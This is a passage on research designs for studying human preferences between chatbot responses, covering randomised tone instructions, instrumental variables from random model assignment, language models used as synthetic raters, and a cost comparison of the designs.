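The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is an early example of both the value and the side effects of randomised instructions. They gave hidden instructions to five language models from 2023. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, another was to sound authoritative and persuasive, and two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked about 60 responses per instruction themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

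| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found about twice as many there (24.6%) as in the uncertain ones (12.5%). The researchers' figures are rough, and with so few responses this difference could be due to chance. But the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures is large for assertive responses, at 22 points, compared with 5 for uncertain ones. This is good evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice.

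The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of responses with refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%. Any effect of the instruction on overall quality scores could therefore come from refusals as well as from tone. Leaving out the refusals, as the main analysis does, can lower the measured error rate without any answer becoming more accurate. Suppose a model makes a factual error in 40% of its answers to the hardest quarter of prompts and in 12% of the rest, for an average of 19%. If the instruction makes it refuse the hardest quarter, the error rate among the remaining responses falls to 12%. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals did not significantly change their conclusions. They suggest another reason for the low error rate in the uncertain responses, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

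The check on tone partly measured quality. A third group of crowdworkers confirmed that the instructions had worked by rating how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, but a response can be persuasive because it is good. Responses in simple language also scored lower for assertiveness, so assertiveness and simplicity had not changed independently.

In a newer version of this experiment, researchers could write the answers first and then change only how confidently they are worded. Checkers would compare the lists of claims, and discard a prompt only if they would discard it for every version.

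### Assigning the model at random

A voting site that picks its chatbots at random is running a kind of experiment. If one model writes longer answers than another, an analyst might use the choice of model as an instrument, meaning a randomly assigned variable that changes length and affects votes only through length. The effect of length on votes would then be the model's effect on votes divided by its effect on length.

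Dafoe and colleagues describe the assumptions behind instrumental variables in their analysis of survey texts. Assignment must be random, and one person's assignment must not affect another's response. The instrument must change the attribute, and it must not do so in opposite directions for different cases. The hardest condition is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through that attribute.

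Models fail this last condition because they differ in much more than length. In the painkiller example, the stronger model's answer is both longer and more accurate. Random assignment would give a correct estimate of the stronger model's overall advantage, but attributing all of that advantage to length would reproduce the raw association.

With many models, an analyst could include several attributes at once. The models must then differ in at least as many independent ways as there are attributes, and the attributes must cover everything raters care about that differs between the models. Leaving one out causes much the same bias as omitting a variable from an ordinary regression.

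Randomising the instructions given to a single model provides a better instrument because the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose an instruction to write 200 words instead of 100 works for 80% of prompts and raises the response's overall chance of being chosen by 4 percentage points. If the instruction changes nothing else, the effect on the prompts where it works is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. The refusals in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues show how that condition can fail.

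### Language models as participants

Replacing human raters with language models could make these experiments much cheaper. Hung and colleagues tested this on six published conjoint studies in political science. They gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each participant's demographic details and the choices that participant had faced.

The models reproduced how often people chose options with each attribute level, and they often got the direction of an effect right. But they predicted individual choices poorly, and none met the researchers' standard. The typical error in the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) was frequently above 5 points, as large as the median human effect. Estimates also differed between models, often by more than sampling error could explain. Changing the randomness of the models' output made much less difference.

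Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models because of their cost, and newer ones may do better. But the models' training data may include the results of these well-known studies, which would make the models look more accurate than they would on a new question. Language models also prefer their own responses more often than people do, which is a problem when they judge chatbot responses.

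Synthetic participants are still useful for finding confusing questions or implausible combinations before paying people. They can also supplement human raters. The choice is the outcome in an experiment, so design-based supervised learning can use human choices on a random sample of pairs to correct the models' choices. The added precision depends on how well the models predict individual choices, and Hung and colleagues found that they were weakest at this.

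### Comparing the designs

The costs below include only participants' pay. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of responses for ratings of quality or tone, and £0.60 for marking errors. Wang and colleagues paid less, an average of £0.84 for eight choices (about £0.10 each), because short tables take less time to read. Sample sizes are for a 55% win rate or an AMCE of 5 points, and assume independent choices.

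For an experiment with 200 prompts and four versions of each response, having one person check tone and another check errors would cost £360, about as much as collecting the choices. Expert checks would cost more.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions that differ in length | Effect of that particular edit on choices | The edit changes nothing else that raters care about | 780 choices, £234, plus checks |
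| Four versions that cross length with accuracy | Effect of each edit, and with a larger sample whether one depends on the other | The same for both edits | About 1,170 choices, £351, plus checks |
| Conjoint experiment with tables | AMCE of each described attribute | No effects of order or earlier pairs; readers infer nothing else from an attribute | 1,560 choices, about £160 |
| Conjoint experiment with written texts | AMCE of each attribute given to the writer | As for tables, and the texts differ only as described | 1,560 choices, £468, plus writing and checks |
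| Hidden instruction to a model | Effect of the whole instruction | For the effect of tone alone, the instruction changes only tone | 780 choices, £234, plus checks for refusals and other side effects |
| Random choice of model | Effect of replacing one model with another | For the effect of length alone, the models differ only in length | Almost nothing on a site that already does this |
| Language models as participants | Effects on those models' choices | To stand in for people, the models must respond as people do | Computing costs, plus a human sample for correction |
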